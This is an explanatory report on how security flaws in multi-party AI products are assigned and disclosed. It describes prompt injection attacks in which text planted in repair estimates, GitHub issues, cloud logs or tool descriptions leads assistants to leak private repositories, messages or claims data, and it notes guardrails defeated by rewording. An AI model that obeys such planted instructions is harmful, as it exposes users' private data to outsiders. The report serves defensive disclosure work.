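# Disclosure timelines for AI flaws shared between model providers, platforms and deployers

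## The parties to an AI product and how flaws are normally disclosed

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of privately reporting a security flaw to those who can fix it, then publishing the details once they have had time to act. It works best when one company both makes and repairs the product. But an AI product often has four or five makers, and some of its flaws are not the responsibility of any single one.

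For example, an insurer's claims staff might use an AI assistant. The model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trained the model and runs it. The platform is the chat product the staff use, which assembles everything the model reads and carries out its tool calls. The insurer is the deployer, which set up the assistant and runs it on its own data. Its IT department has switched on a connector, a small tool server from an outside software firm that can look up claims and send email. The assistant also reads repair estimates from a shared folder, where garages can edit their own files. One estimate contains an instruction to email other customers' claims to an outside address, and the assistant follows it.

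| Party | What it controls | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and the filters around it | How readily the model obeys an instruction buried in a file |
| Platform | The text that reaches the model, the choice of connectors, the approval prompts | Whether sending an email needs a click from a person |
| Author of the tool server | The server's code, its tool descriptions, the permissions it requests | Whether the email tool accepts any address |
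| Deployer | Which connectors run, on whose accounts, over which files | Whether an assistant that reads outsiders' files can send email at all |
| File-storage service | Sharing rules and the access it grants to connectors | How finely a customer can limit that access |

Whoever typed the sentence also controls it, but won't provide a fix. The insurer can act fastest, by disconnecting the email tool the same afternoon, but it would lose a useful function and wouldn't protect other companies with the same arrangement. The model provider and the platform can reach far more customers, but neither chose to combine an email tool with a folder that strangers can edit.

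One company can fill several of these roles. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is both model provider and platform, but control is still divided. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late 2026, one group of settings determines whether staff can install a plugin, another determines which accounts and actions its apps can use, and the outside service keeps its own permissions, which installation cannot override. The same page directs users of the plugin for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to Coinbase for questions about transactions, which OpenAI's staff cannot see or reverse, and to OpenAI for help installing the plugin or linking an account. This is a sensible rule for customer support, but it doesn't settle who should receive a report of a security flaw in the connection between Coinbase and ChatGPT.

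### Plugins, custom GPTs, MCP servers and integrations

"Connector" here means any add-on that lets a model read data or take actions in another system. Vendors have renamed and replaced these add-ons so often that a flaw report needs to include a date and the exact product name.

OpenAI launched the original ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, and developers built thousands of them. On November 6, 2023, OpenAI removed them from the ChatGPT home screen, as Gizmodo reported, and steered developers towards custom GPTs. A notice on its developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, gave the cut-off as March 19, 2024 for new plugin conversations and April 9 for existing ones. OpenAI revived the name in July 2026, when it renamed its App Directory the Plugin Directory, according to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026). A plugin is now a package that can hold skills (written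 instructions for a task), apps that link to outside accounts, templates for administrators and interactive extensions. Some plugins contain only skills and connect to nothing.

OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* describes a custom GPT as a version of ChatGPT that a customer configures with instructions, sample prompts and reference material. It can also call outside services through "actions". For GPTs built in a company's own workspace, the workspace owner lists the internet domains that actions may reach, and an empty list blocks them all. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs. According to its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, affected Enterprise customers lose the ability to create new GPTs on October 26, 2026, and the standard retirement date is December 11, 2026, with an extension to February 11, 2027 for some. A custom GPT found to have a flaw this month may therefore be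 retired within days, while its instructions and files, and perhaps the flaw, move into a plugin.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Before it, each new data source needed its own custom code. Under MCP, a developer writes a server that exposes data or a tool, and any application with an MCP client can connect to it. Anthropic released the standard on November 25, 2024, and *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic, 2024) came with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems. A year later, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025), by the protocol's lead maintainer, reported 10,000 active servers and support from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. It also announced that Anthropic was donating MCP to the foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation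 with Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as founding contributors (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The protocol's rules are therefore held by an organization separate from any one model provider and from the thousands of people who write servers.

Enterprise integrations link an assistant to a company's internal systems, such as its mail, files and databases. Anthropic let business customers test such links from the day it launched MCP. In April 2026 OpenAI added shared agents that a team sets up for long-running work across its tools. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents them as a development of custom GPTs. The deployer of an integration builds part of the system itself, since it picks the accounts and permissions and sometimes writes the tool server. It can therefore introduce a flaw as well as be harmed by one.

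### Prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and the contents of any file or web page as one run of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but no hard barrier separates instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text in the data that the model then follows as an instruction. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the text comes from a document, web page or tool, as in the insurer's case, rather than from the user.

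The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Attackers can also use tools, because a tool can return almost any text to the model. The model also reads tools' descriptions when choosing between them, so a description can influence which tool it picks.

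The planted sentence passes from one organisation's system to the next because each does something legitimate with it. The storage service delivers a file to a user who may read it. The model interprets the text, the platform passes on the resulting request, and the tool server sends an email under the insurer's authority. Security engineers have long called this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program with wide permissions acts for someone who has few. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool attached to a procurement agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because the agent did take those actions.

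Most remedies for AI flaws are mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful but do not remove it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend filters for injected prompts, but say that input controls of this kind are only a partial mitigation. A model provider can make its model follow planted instructions less often, but it cannot send the insurer a patch that removes the flaw.

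### Disclosure between two parties

Ordinary disclosure involves a finder and a vendor. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports between researchers and companies. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment, when users install the fix.

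CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is the fullest recent official account of the vendor's side. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote the guide with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. In the guide's model, the company publishes a policy on how to report a flaw and what testing is permitted. It acknowledges each report within a stated time, for example two or three business days. Staff then check the report and judge how serious the flaw is. Developers write a fix, look for other flaws of the same class and show the result to the researcher, who can confirm that it works. The company then assigns a CVE identifier, a public reference number for the flaw, and publishes an advisory that customers can read without logging in. Until then, both sides keep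 the flaw confidential for an agreed period, called the embargo, which is commonly 90 days.

All this assumes a single vendor with a single fix. CISA and its partners take their definition of a "supplier" from the CVE programme, which describes an organisation that is "typically responsible for and capable of" investigating reports and developing fixes or mitigations. In the insurer's case, responsibility and capability lie with different parties, since the party best placed to stop the leak today did not write any of the software. The problem is older than AI products. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, observed in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that the founding work on disclosure, including the international standards, had concentrated on one researcher dealing with one vendor. For larger cases,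 the 2026 guide recommends intermediaries where they help and warns that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak, but its steps still describe one supplier handling its own product.

Several of those steps are harder with AI products. To validate a report, the vendor has to reproduce the flaw, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent can act differently on two identical prompts. A model provider that tests its model alone, without the email tool and the shared folder, may find nothing wrong.

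The deployer's place in the sequence is also awkward. In CERT/CC's table of roles, deployers have no task during remediation; they receive the advisory and then install the fix. A companion diagram shows the reporter informing the deployer directly, as an optional route. For the insurer, the order in the table is nearly reversed. And when a provider changes a hosted model on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so an advisory mainly serves to tell deployers that they were exposed and should check their logs.

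FIRST defines "remediation" broadly enough to include a change to configuration or documentation. By that definition, a vendor that adds a suitable warning to its manual has remediated the flaw. If nobody can remove the flaw, a warning may be all the reporter gets.

### Vertical and horizontal supply chains

Coordinators have dealt with shared flaws for decades, and CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* sorts them by who has to write the fix.

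In a vertical supply chain, many products contain the same faulty component. Its maker, the upstream party, writes one fix, and the downstream parties build that fix into their own products. CERT/CC gives the example of Android phones around 2015. The developer of a software library fixed the flaw, Google added the fix to Android, the handset maker updated its own version of Android, and the mobile carrier tested that version before the phone's owner received it. Each extra step made the fix less likely to arrive promptly, or at all.

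MCP Inspector, a program that developers use to test MCP servers, is a small AI example. It accepted unverified input, which let an attacker run code on the developer's machine. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists a single identifier for the flaw, CVE-2025-49596, and a single fix, in version 0.14.1. The maintainers wrote the fix and everyone else only had to update, so the case did not call for new disclosure rules.

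In a horizontal supply chain, many products contain the same mistake but not the same code, so each vendor has to write its own fix. The mistake can come from a faulty or vague protocol, or from insecure sample code that developers copy from tutorials. In one such case, CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to secure their connections properly, and it dealt with thousands of vendors. The 2002 disclosure of flaws in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, remains among the most complex that CERT/CC has coordinated. Vendors test their products against a protocol's specification and reference code, so an error in either usually reaches every product that supports the feature. Each of those vendors may also have its own vertical chain of customers.

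CERT/CC calls horizontal cases rare, but MCP looks likely to produce more of them. The NSA describes the protocol as having a "flexible and underspecified design". Authorisation is optional, and the core specification does not require access tokens to expire and leaves comprehensive audit logs to whoever writes the software. If a thousand servers lack a login check because the specification never required one, each server's developer has to add it. The protocol's maintainers could tighten the specification, but that would not fix servers already running. They also state in their documentation, which the NSA quotes, that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." Parties can disagree for a long time about whether a gap of this kind is a flaw in the protocol or in each product built on it, as they did over the way MCP launches commands on a user's computer.

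Prompt injection fits both the horizontal and the vertical pattern. Each model provider has to harden its own models, and every product built on a model inherits that model's weakness and any improvements the provider makes.

### When only the combination is unsafe

Some flaws fit neither pattern because each component works as its maker specified, and the danger appears only when someone connects them. These can be called "combination flaws". The insurer's leak is an example, since reading shared files and sending email are both features that became dangerous only when combined.

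The NSA reports a real case involving the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users who connected it gave its tools blanket permission to act on their behalf in both private and public code repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. Both actions were within the permission the user had granted. One could fairly argue that the server should have offered narrower permissions, which would make this an ordinary design flaw with an obvious owner. Whether a case counts as an ordinary design flaw therefore depends largely on what one thinks a component should have prevented.

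Responsibility for a flaw demonstrated with WhatsApp is harder to assign. Researchers connected an AI application to a trusted third-party MCP server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server did not interact with WhatsApp, but it supplied tool descriptions that the application routinely passed to the model, and these made the application expose the user's messages. The malicious server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use. Reporting the flaw to that server's operator would be pointless, and the trusted server had answered a request from a client it had reason to trust. That leaves the application, which let a description change without asking the user again, and the protocol, under which an approved server can often change without fresh approval.

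The closest official wording comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who describe cascading failures that result "not from a single bug" but from the way the parts connect and act on their own. Their scenario only partly fits this description, since it begins with a small fault in how agents hand tasks to one another and later involves a malicious or misconfigured tool. They also warn that when several agents share a task, it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error.

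Someone reporting a combination flaw first has trouble filing it, because a CVE identifier refers to one vulnerability in one product or shared component, and there is no obvious product to name. Each vendor can test its own part, find that it behaves as documented, and close the report in good faith.

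## Working out which party can fix which part

When every vendor can truthfully say that its own part works as documented, it is more useful for a reporter to ask who could stop the attack than who is at fault. To find out, the reporter lists the conditions in the system that must all hold for the harm to occur, so changing any one of them stops the attack. For each condition, the reporter works out who controls it, whether that party could change it alone, what useful function the change would remove, and how many users it would protect.

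### The chain of conditions

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the Zurich security company Invariant Labs on May 26, 2025, describes an attack on people who connect an AI assistant to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. Suppose such a user has one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an "issue", normally a bug report, on the public repository, and a stranger files one that contains instructions for an AI. When the owner later asks the assistant to look through the open issues, it reads the planted text, opens the private repositories and puts what it finds into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where the stranger can read it.

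Invariant demonstrated this on repositories it had set up for the purpose, using the Claude Desktop application and the Claude 4 Opus model. The leaked material included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America. Every tool in the demonstration was genuine, whereas the NSA's account of the risk in this server involves a malicious or compromised tool.

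The developer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, reduced the case to three conditions: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. These conditions are a good starting point for analysing almost any leak through prompt injection, but they are too coarse for assigning fixes because several organisations can share control of a single condition. The reporter should keep splitting conditions until each has one main controller, and should include those that seem too harmless to mention.

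| Condition | Controller | Possible fix or mitigation | Users protected | Function lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text reaches the assistant | GitHub, through its MCP server | Hide text from people who lack permission to change the code | Anyone who turns the filter on, or everyone if it were the default | The assistant cannot sort or answer outsiders' bug reports |
| The model obeys that text | Anthropic, as model provider | Train the model to resist planted instructions | Everyone who uses the model, but only partly | Little, unless the model starts refusing legitimate requests |
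| The assistant can read private repositories | The user or their employer | Issue an access token for one repository only | That user or organisation | Work that spans several repositories |
| The assistant can publish where the stranger can look | The user or their employer, through the server's settings | Run the server in read-only mode | That user or organisation | Opening pull requests and posting comments |
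| Nothing interrupts the move from private to public | Anthropic, as maker of Claude Desktop | Allow one repository per session, or insist on approval before anything goes public | All users of that application | Work across repositories, or time spent on approvals |

Each fix in the table is incomplete, leaves some people unprotected or has other drawbacks. The third is the quickest, since the user can replace a token the same day, but it helps nobody else. The second reaches the most people but is the least certain to work. A reporter would reasonably ask for the third at once and also press for the first or the fifth, which could protect a whole user base.

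The "function lost" column deserves as much care as the others, because a vendor will raise it if the reporter doesn't. In its documentation for the filter in the first row, GitHub lists jobs that require reading outsiders' text, such as sorting new issues, detecting spam and building public dashboards, as cases for leaving the filter off. The third row has a similar problem. Invariant recommends limiting an assistant to the repositories it needs, but concedes that token permissions are often too rigid for the work people want to do. It instead proposes limiting each session to one repository, using a product that Invariant sells to enforce the rule.

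Reporters also need to check that each condition holds in the real system. *ACaM* (2026) presents an automated method for mapping what an AI agent can read and do, then searching the map for routes an attacker could use. Its largest source of false positives was agents reading internal files, which the search treated as possible carriers of planted instructions. A file can only carry an outsider's instruction if an outsider can write to it. The insurer's shared folder meets that condition because garages edit their own estimates. If only claims staff could edit the folder, the attacker would first have to take over a staff account, and the report would be much weaker.

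### Swapping one component at a time

A chain on paper is partly guesswork about which conditions are necessary. The reporter can test it by trying to reproduce the flaw, on accounts they own, with one component changed and everything else held fixed. They might run the same planted text with a different model, then with the original model on a different platform, then with the original model and platform but a different connector that does the same job. If they change two components at once, they can't tell which change mattered.

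If the leak continues after the model is changed, the first model was not a necessary part of the chain, and a report to its provider alone would leave other people exposed. If the leak stops, the new model may resist planted instructions in general, or the wording may just have suited the old one. Under either explanation, the reporter has found a possible mitigation but has not proved that the original model was defective.

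*LogJack* (2026) shows how to organise such a test. The study placed instructions in cloud logs, which AI debugging agents read when something breaks, and ran the same texts against eight models from seven companies. It included two models from Anthropic to test whether resistance varied within one provider's range. It also varied the operator's standing instructions. One version said the agent could investigate and fix problems, another told it to report its findings without executing any fixes, and a third told it to carry out fixes directly. A deployer normally writes these instructions, so varying them separates what the deployer could change from what the model provider could.

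The researchers ran each combination five times, because a model can respond differently to identical input. This allows a useful comparison across many planted texts, but five runs are weak evidence about a single flaw. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent runs, the highest success rate *p* still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For five runs, *p* is about 45%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 runs without a success. A vendor that closes a report after two failed attempts, or a reporter who declares a model safe after five, is relying on too little evidence.

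A report should also name the exact model and version tested, because a vendor that runs a stronger model may fail to reproduce the result and conclude that the flaw isn't real. All of *ACaM*'s exploits, for example, succeeded with qwen2.5:7b, a small model with minimal safety training. Using a weak model is a sensible way to test the rest of a chain, since it largely removes the model's resistance from the experiment, but the report should give the success rate on the vendor's own model next to the rate on the weak one.

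Invariant stated that its finding affects any agent that uses GitHub's server, whatever the model or application. The experiments in its post used only Claude Desktop and one model, so the broader claim rested on reasoning about the design. Later evidence supports part of that claim. In July 2026, *GitLost*, by Sasi Levi of Noma Security, described much the same chain in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product in which an AI agent backed by Claude or GitHub Copilot responds automatically to events in a repository. Levi set up a workflow that could read an organisation's other repositories and post comments. An issue filed by an outsider led the agent to publish the contents of a private file.

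Evidently, neither Claude Desktop nor a person typing a question was necessary. But Levi's setup differed from Invariant's in several ways at once, so comparing the two can't show how much the model, the platform or the permissions contributed. The unattended agent also lacks one safeguard, because nobody is there to approve or refuse individual actions.

### Salt Labs: three flaws with three kinds of owner

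Some reports that seem to describe one multi-party flaw turn out to describe several separate flaws when the reporter writes out the chain. This happened with the original ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Aviad Carmel, 2024) describes flaws that researchers at Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, found in the plugins in 2023. All the flaws arose while a user was installing a plugin and linking an account, but they did not depend on one another.

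The first flaw was in ChatGPT, which did not properly confirm that the user had started a plugin's installation. Someone who clicked a link prepared by an attacker could install the attacker's plugin, which might then receive their messages. OpenAI had included the standard safeguard, a value that ties each installation to the person who began it, but an attacker could guess the value. Only OpenAI could fix this, and one fix would protect every ChatGPT user.

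The second flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that other developers used to build plugins. Its login service issued access codes without checking who was asking. Carmel showed that an attacker could exploit this to reach private GitHub repositories through AskTheCode, a plugin that answers questions about a user's code. The makers of AskTheCode had not written the faulty service and could at most have stopped using it. PluginLab's repair covered dozens of plugins, which makes this an ordinary vertical case.

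The third was a mistake repeated across several plugins, which did not check the address to which they sent a user's login code. Some checked only part of it. Carmel used a plugin called Charts, by Kesem AI, as an example. Each developer had to correct its own plugin, as in a horizontal supply chain, but OpenAI had some influence too. Its developer documentation explained the login process with little attention to security, and Carmel asked OpenAI to add a sentence about this check. Better documentation might have kept the mistake out of new plugins, but it would not have repaired existing ones.

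Because the flaws were separate, Salt could report them separately. It found the ChatGPT flaw on June 25, 2023 and sent OpenAI the details on July 10. It reported the other flaws to PluginLab and Kesem AI that September. PluginLab replied that it had investigated at once, fixed the problem and found no sign that anyone had compromised user data. It also notified its users. After all three companies had fixed their flaws, Salt sent them a draft on February 27, 2024, and published on March 13, eight months after the first report. Salt Security (2024) said in its press release that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

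Carmel found the third flaw in several plugins, but the published timeline names only one of their makers, Kesem AI. Users of the other plugins may have stayed exposed until a developer happened to read the post, or until OpenAI ended new plugin conversations six days after the post appeared. Carmel considered custom GPTs a major improvement, partly because ChatGPT warned users whenever it was about to send data to an outside company, but said they did not fully solve the problem.

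### Invariant Labs: a flaw without a code fault

The GitHub finding does not divide in this way, because removing any one of its conditions prevents the attack. Invariant wrote that it was "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself" and that GitHub alone could not fix it by patching the server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise reported that the demonstration used no bug in the server, which reaches private data because it works on the user's own account.

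Invariant's post includes no disclosure timeline and no reply from GitHub. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, Akhilesh Arora later looked for an official response and a CVE identifier and found neither. A community member filed a reproduction of the problem with the server's maintainers in August 2025, and it went stale without an official answer.

GitHub did change the server, however. GitHub (2025) announced in August that the hosted version would check tool calls involving public repositories for exposed credentials such as passwords and access keys. This blocks credential leaks, but it would not have caught the salary or the relocation plan in Invariant's demonstration. That December, GitHub (2025) added three more controls. The server now strips hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, users can choose exactly which tools to load, and an optional Lockdown mode keeps out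 public content from people without permission to change the code. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a hands-on check from August, describes the same restriction in Lockdown mode.

Stripping hidden text does not stop instructions written in plain, visible English, which Invariant and Levi both used. Lockdown mode stops the attack for users who switch it on. Invariant's statement about GitHub was therefore too strong if it meant that no server change could stop the attack. It was right in a narrower sense, because the server cannot distinguish a stranger's useful bug report from a harmful one, so the filter has to discard both. When a user of the server first proposed such a filter, DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called it interesting but, for this reason, crude.

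Lockdown mode later had a real bug of its own. When several people shared one running copy of the server, it checked everyone's access with the first person's credentials, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*. As a result, it could pass an outsider's text to the model as if a trusted colleague had written it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected and rates the severity at 6.0 out of 10. This flaw had one owner and an obvious repair, and it received an identifier. Someone who searches for a GitHub MCP vulnerability today may find this entry, update the server and believe they have dealt with Invariant's finding. Updating does not remove that problem unless they also turn on Lockdown mode.

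GitHub did even less in response to Levi's finding. Noma proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing access keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July 2026 that GitHub had not added the note and had not answered questions from The Register, although it knew that Noma was about to publish.

### Who should have to fix it

The table shows who can act, but several parties usually can, and each may prefer that another do it. People cite four grounds for deciding who should.

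The party that set an unsafe default has the clearest duty under existing rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, govern the organisations that assign CVE identifiers. Under these rules, an assigner should generally count an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, especially if it allows direct exploitation or behaves in a way users would not expect. The assigner may make an exception for a well-documented, widely known default, and should not count a well-understood change that an authorised user makes to the default as a vulnerability.

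Vendors can fairly point out that Claude Desktop asked for approval of each tool call by default, and that the users at risk were those who had chosen "always allow". But heavy users predictably make that choice. As DevClass noted, checking every call becomes a burden, and approval protects people only if they read the details each time. Vendors shouldn't get full credit for a default that users will soon turn off because it gets in the way of ordinary work.

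Lawyers and economists often prefer to place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In the GitHub case, a fix by the platform may take less total work than leaving the problem to users. One user can narrow a token in minutes, but every user has to do it, including those who have never heard of prompt injection. If a thousand customers each need an hour, a platform that spends five hundred hours building a safe setting halves the total work. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on users. It argues that developers now leave security to the model, through vague prompts, or to end users who cannot fully judge the risk, and that agents have outgrown the expertise of both groups. It proposes ready-made protection, such as a hardened isolated environment that a developer can add with a simple call.

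Others would place the duty on whoever holds the exposed data. Customers entrusted their files to the insurer, which knows which ones are confidential and chose to connect an email tool to a folder that strangers can edit. Model providers' strongest argument is that they cannot know what a deployer will connect. Invariant similarly wrote that training cannot anticipate the security needs of every deployment. Invariant has an interest in that conclusion because it sells protection that works outside the model, but the conclusion seems correct, since no amount of training could teach a model that one particular insurer's repair estimates must never prompt it to send an email.

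But a provider that markets its model for work with private files and outside tools knows that many customers will combine the two, even if it can't name them. The platform knows what a deployer has connected, because it assembles the list of tools for every session. It could warn the user, or require approval, whenever a session combines private data, text from strangers and a way to publish. The provider's argument is therefore much stronger for a company that only supplies a model than for one that also runs the platform, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The deployer can answer that it has to rely on guardrails that others built, and GitHub's failed in Levi's tests.

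Profit is the least useful basis for deciding who should write a fix, because the party that earns the money often doesn't control the code. GitHub gives its MCP server away as open-source software, and many connector authors earn nothing. Assigning repairs by revenue would excuse an unpaid author who wrote faulty code and burden a provider that cannot edit it. Profit is a better basis for deciding who should pay. A company that earns money from connecting systems should bear some of the cost when those connections leak, for example by funding security reviews of popular connectors.

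The party that could protect the most people with a single change, at a tolerable loss of function, should probably have the strongest duty to make a lasting fix. Meanwhile, the deployer has a duty to protect its own data without waiting for the others to agree. In the GitHub case, GitHub should document the risk and make Lockdown mode easy to find, platform makers should warn about dangerous combinations, and users should narrow their tokens' permissions today. A vendor may still reject such a report, because its scope rules may exclude the flaw even if the vendor could help fix it.

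### Common errors in assigning a flaw

The most frequent mistake is to call a combination flaw a model bug. The model is the part that visibly misbehaves, so a report about Invariant's demonstration could easily have read "Claude leaks private repositories". Claude's provider might then train against that example and leave the broad token and the public pull request unchanged. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes defences that rely on prompts alone as brittle, because attackers adapt their wording to get past them. It recommends adding limited permissions, isolated environments, user confirmation and independent checks on an agent's plans. In Levi's tests, a small change of wording defeated GitHub's guardrails. Under the CVE rules, getting past an inherently imperfect filter does not normally count as a vulnerability, so the vendor can properly close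 a report that describes only the bypass.

Naming the wrong product is nearly as common, even among careful researchers. Invariant introduces its finding as a critical vulnerability "with the official GitHub MCP server" but explains further down the post that the server's code is not at fault. Readers who stop at the headline will wait for a patch that isn't coming. A better title would name the combination that causes the problem, such as "AI assistants with access to public and private GitHub repositories can leak private data".

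People who report flaws can also split one root cause into many bugs. Someone who tested plugins one by one in 2023 might have sent a separate report for each of dozens of plugins when the fault in all of them was PluginLab's. Press coverage can encourage this. SecurityWeek placed the flaw in the AskTheCode plugin, although Carmel had said it was in the underlying framework, not in AskTheCode. A user of another PluginLab plugin would have had no reason to think the story concerned them.

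The CVE Program's counting rules help check this, even for a flaw that will never receive an identifier. Their main test is whether two problems can be fixed independently. Products that share vulnerable code get one identifier, as the PluginLab plugins would have. Products that contain the same mistake in separate code should get separate identifiers, which fits the plugins that failed to check an address. If the flaw comes from a shared specification, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier unless there was no safe way to follow the specification, in which case one identifier covers them all. The dispute over how MCP launches commands is also largely about whether safe use is possible.

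Under the same rules, conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination should count as one vulnerability, so the five rows of the GitHub table should be reported together. If a reporter filed them separately, GitHub would receive a report that its server shows issues to people, Anthropic would receive one that its model follows instructions, and both could reply that the product is working as intended. Each party needs to see the whole chain, with its own condition marked.

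The opposite error is to merge unrelated flaws because they turned up in one product. One of the agents that *ACaM* examined had two confirmed flaws: it loaded saved data in an unsafe way that let an attacker run code, and it failed to check who could open a record. A single report could easily have covered both, but fixing one would not have fixed the other. If the developer had closed the report after the first repair, nobody would have been tracking the other flaw.

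## Reporting to several parties: scope rules, channels and order

Tracing the conditions an attack depends on shows which organisations could stop it, but any of them may refuse the report. Each vendor's disclosure policy sets out which products and kinds of flaw it covers, and a flaw that involves another company's connector can fall outside every policy. Before contacting anyone, the reporter needs to know what each organisation accepts and whether it will tell the others.

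### What AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They chose the vendors from product listings in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms (which run reward schemes for people who report flaws) and through search engines. They found no public reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

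The researchers sorted the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors explained which AI reports they wanted or offered a separate channel for them. The 115 "silent" vendors took reports but had no rules about AI. The researchers called the other 103 "restrictive", which is harsh for most of them, since 96 had no channel and only seven refused AI reports outright. Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had a policy that did not mention AI, but it had patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code.

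Whether a flaw is in scope depends partly on how the policy describes it. The study counted how often policies included or excluded each type:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
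| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated fits both the first and third rows. No policy in the study excluded reports that an outsider can read private repositories, but four excluded prompt injection. A report should therefore describe the harm first and then explain the injection. The counts are small, and they cover published policies, which may differ from how staff treat actual reports. The sample also leaves out most small connector authors, who are probably harder to reach than the 36% figure suggests.

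### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has changed its position since the study. In 2025 it was one of eight vendors that accepted AI issues only through a side channel that paid no rewards, and it argued that such issues were not standalone flaws it could fix directly. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts some of them. It covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. SecurityWeek reported that the programme also accepts flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that could cause material harm, and that it pays up to $7,500. Jailbreaks remain out of scope.

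OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least 50% of the time. Five successes in five independent runs are enough, because the calculation used earlier for failed attempts then gives a success rate of about 55% or higher with 95% confidence. A reporter whose attack sometimes fails needs more runs. For example, 15 successes in 20 runs would be enough.

The announcement doesn't mention custom GPTs, so a report about one should identify the hijacked agent and the harm to its user. Testers must also comply with the terms of any third party involved. OpenAI's permission to test ChatGPT does not cover the company that provides a connector.

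OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security programmes, but the announcement does not commit it to contacting a connector's author. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies to flaws that OpenAI itself discovers in other organisations' software, so it does not promise to relay reporters' findings. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and other model-safety problems from its policy on CVE identifiers, so a safety report could earn a reward without producing a public reference number that deployers can look up.

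In 2025, Piao and colleagues placed Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the nine vendors most supportive of AI reports. Anthropic sought reports about the safety of its Claude models. Google had a separate reward programme for abuse risks and rejected jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That reason would not rule out the insurer's leak, because a garage's text affects someone else's session. Microsoft published its own severity ratings for AI flaws and revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor. SecurityWeek has reported that Microsoft expanded its bounty programme to third-party code. This could help with a faulty component inside a Microsoft service, but less obviously with a connector that a customer added.

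These positions leave much of the connector question open. Across the nine vendors' policies, the researchers counted only three mentions of plugins or programming interfaces as products in scope. A reporter can settle this by briefly asking the company, without giving details of the flaw, whether it handles flaws involving a third party's server and whether it will contact that server's author. GitHub, whose MCP server featured in Invariant's demonstration, was in the side-channel group with OpenAI. It explained one exclusion by saying it accepted a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability.

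Policies also change quickly. The study found 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. A reporter should save a dated copy of each policy on the day they send the report, in case a vendor later disputes what was in scope.

### Who receives reports about MCP

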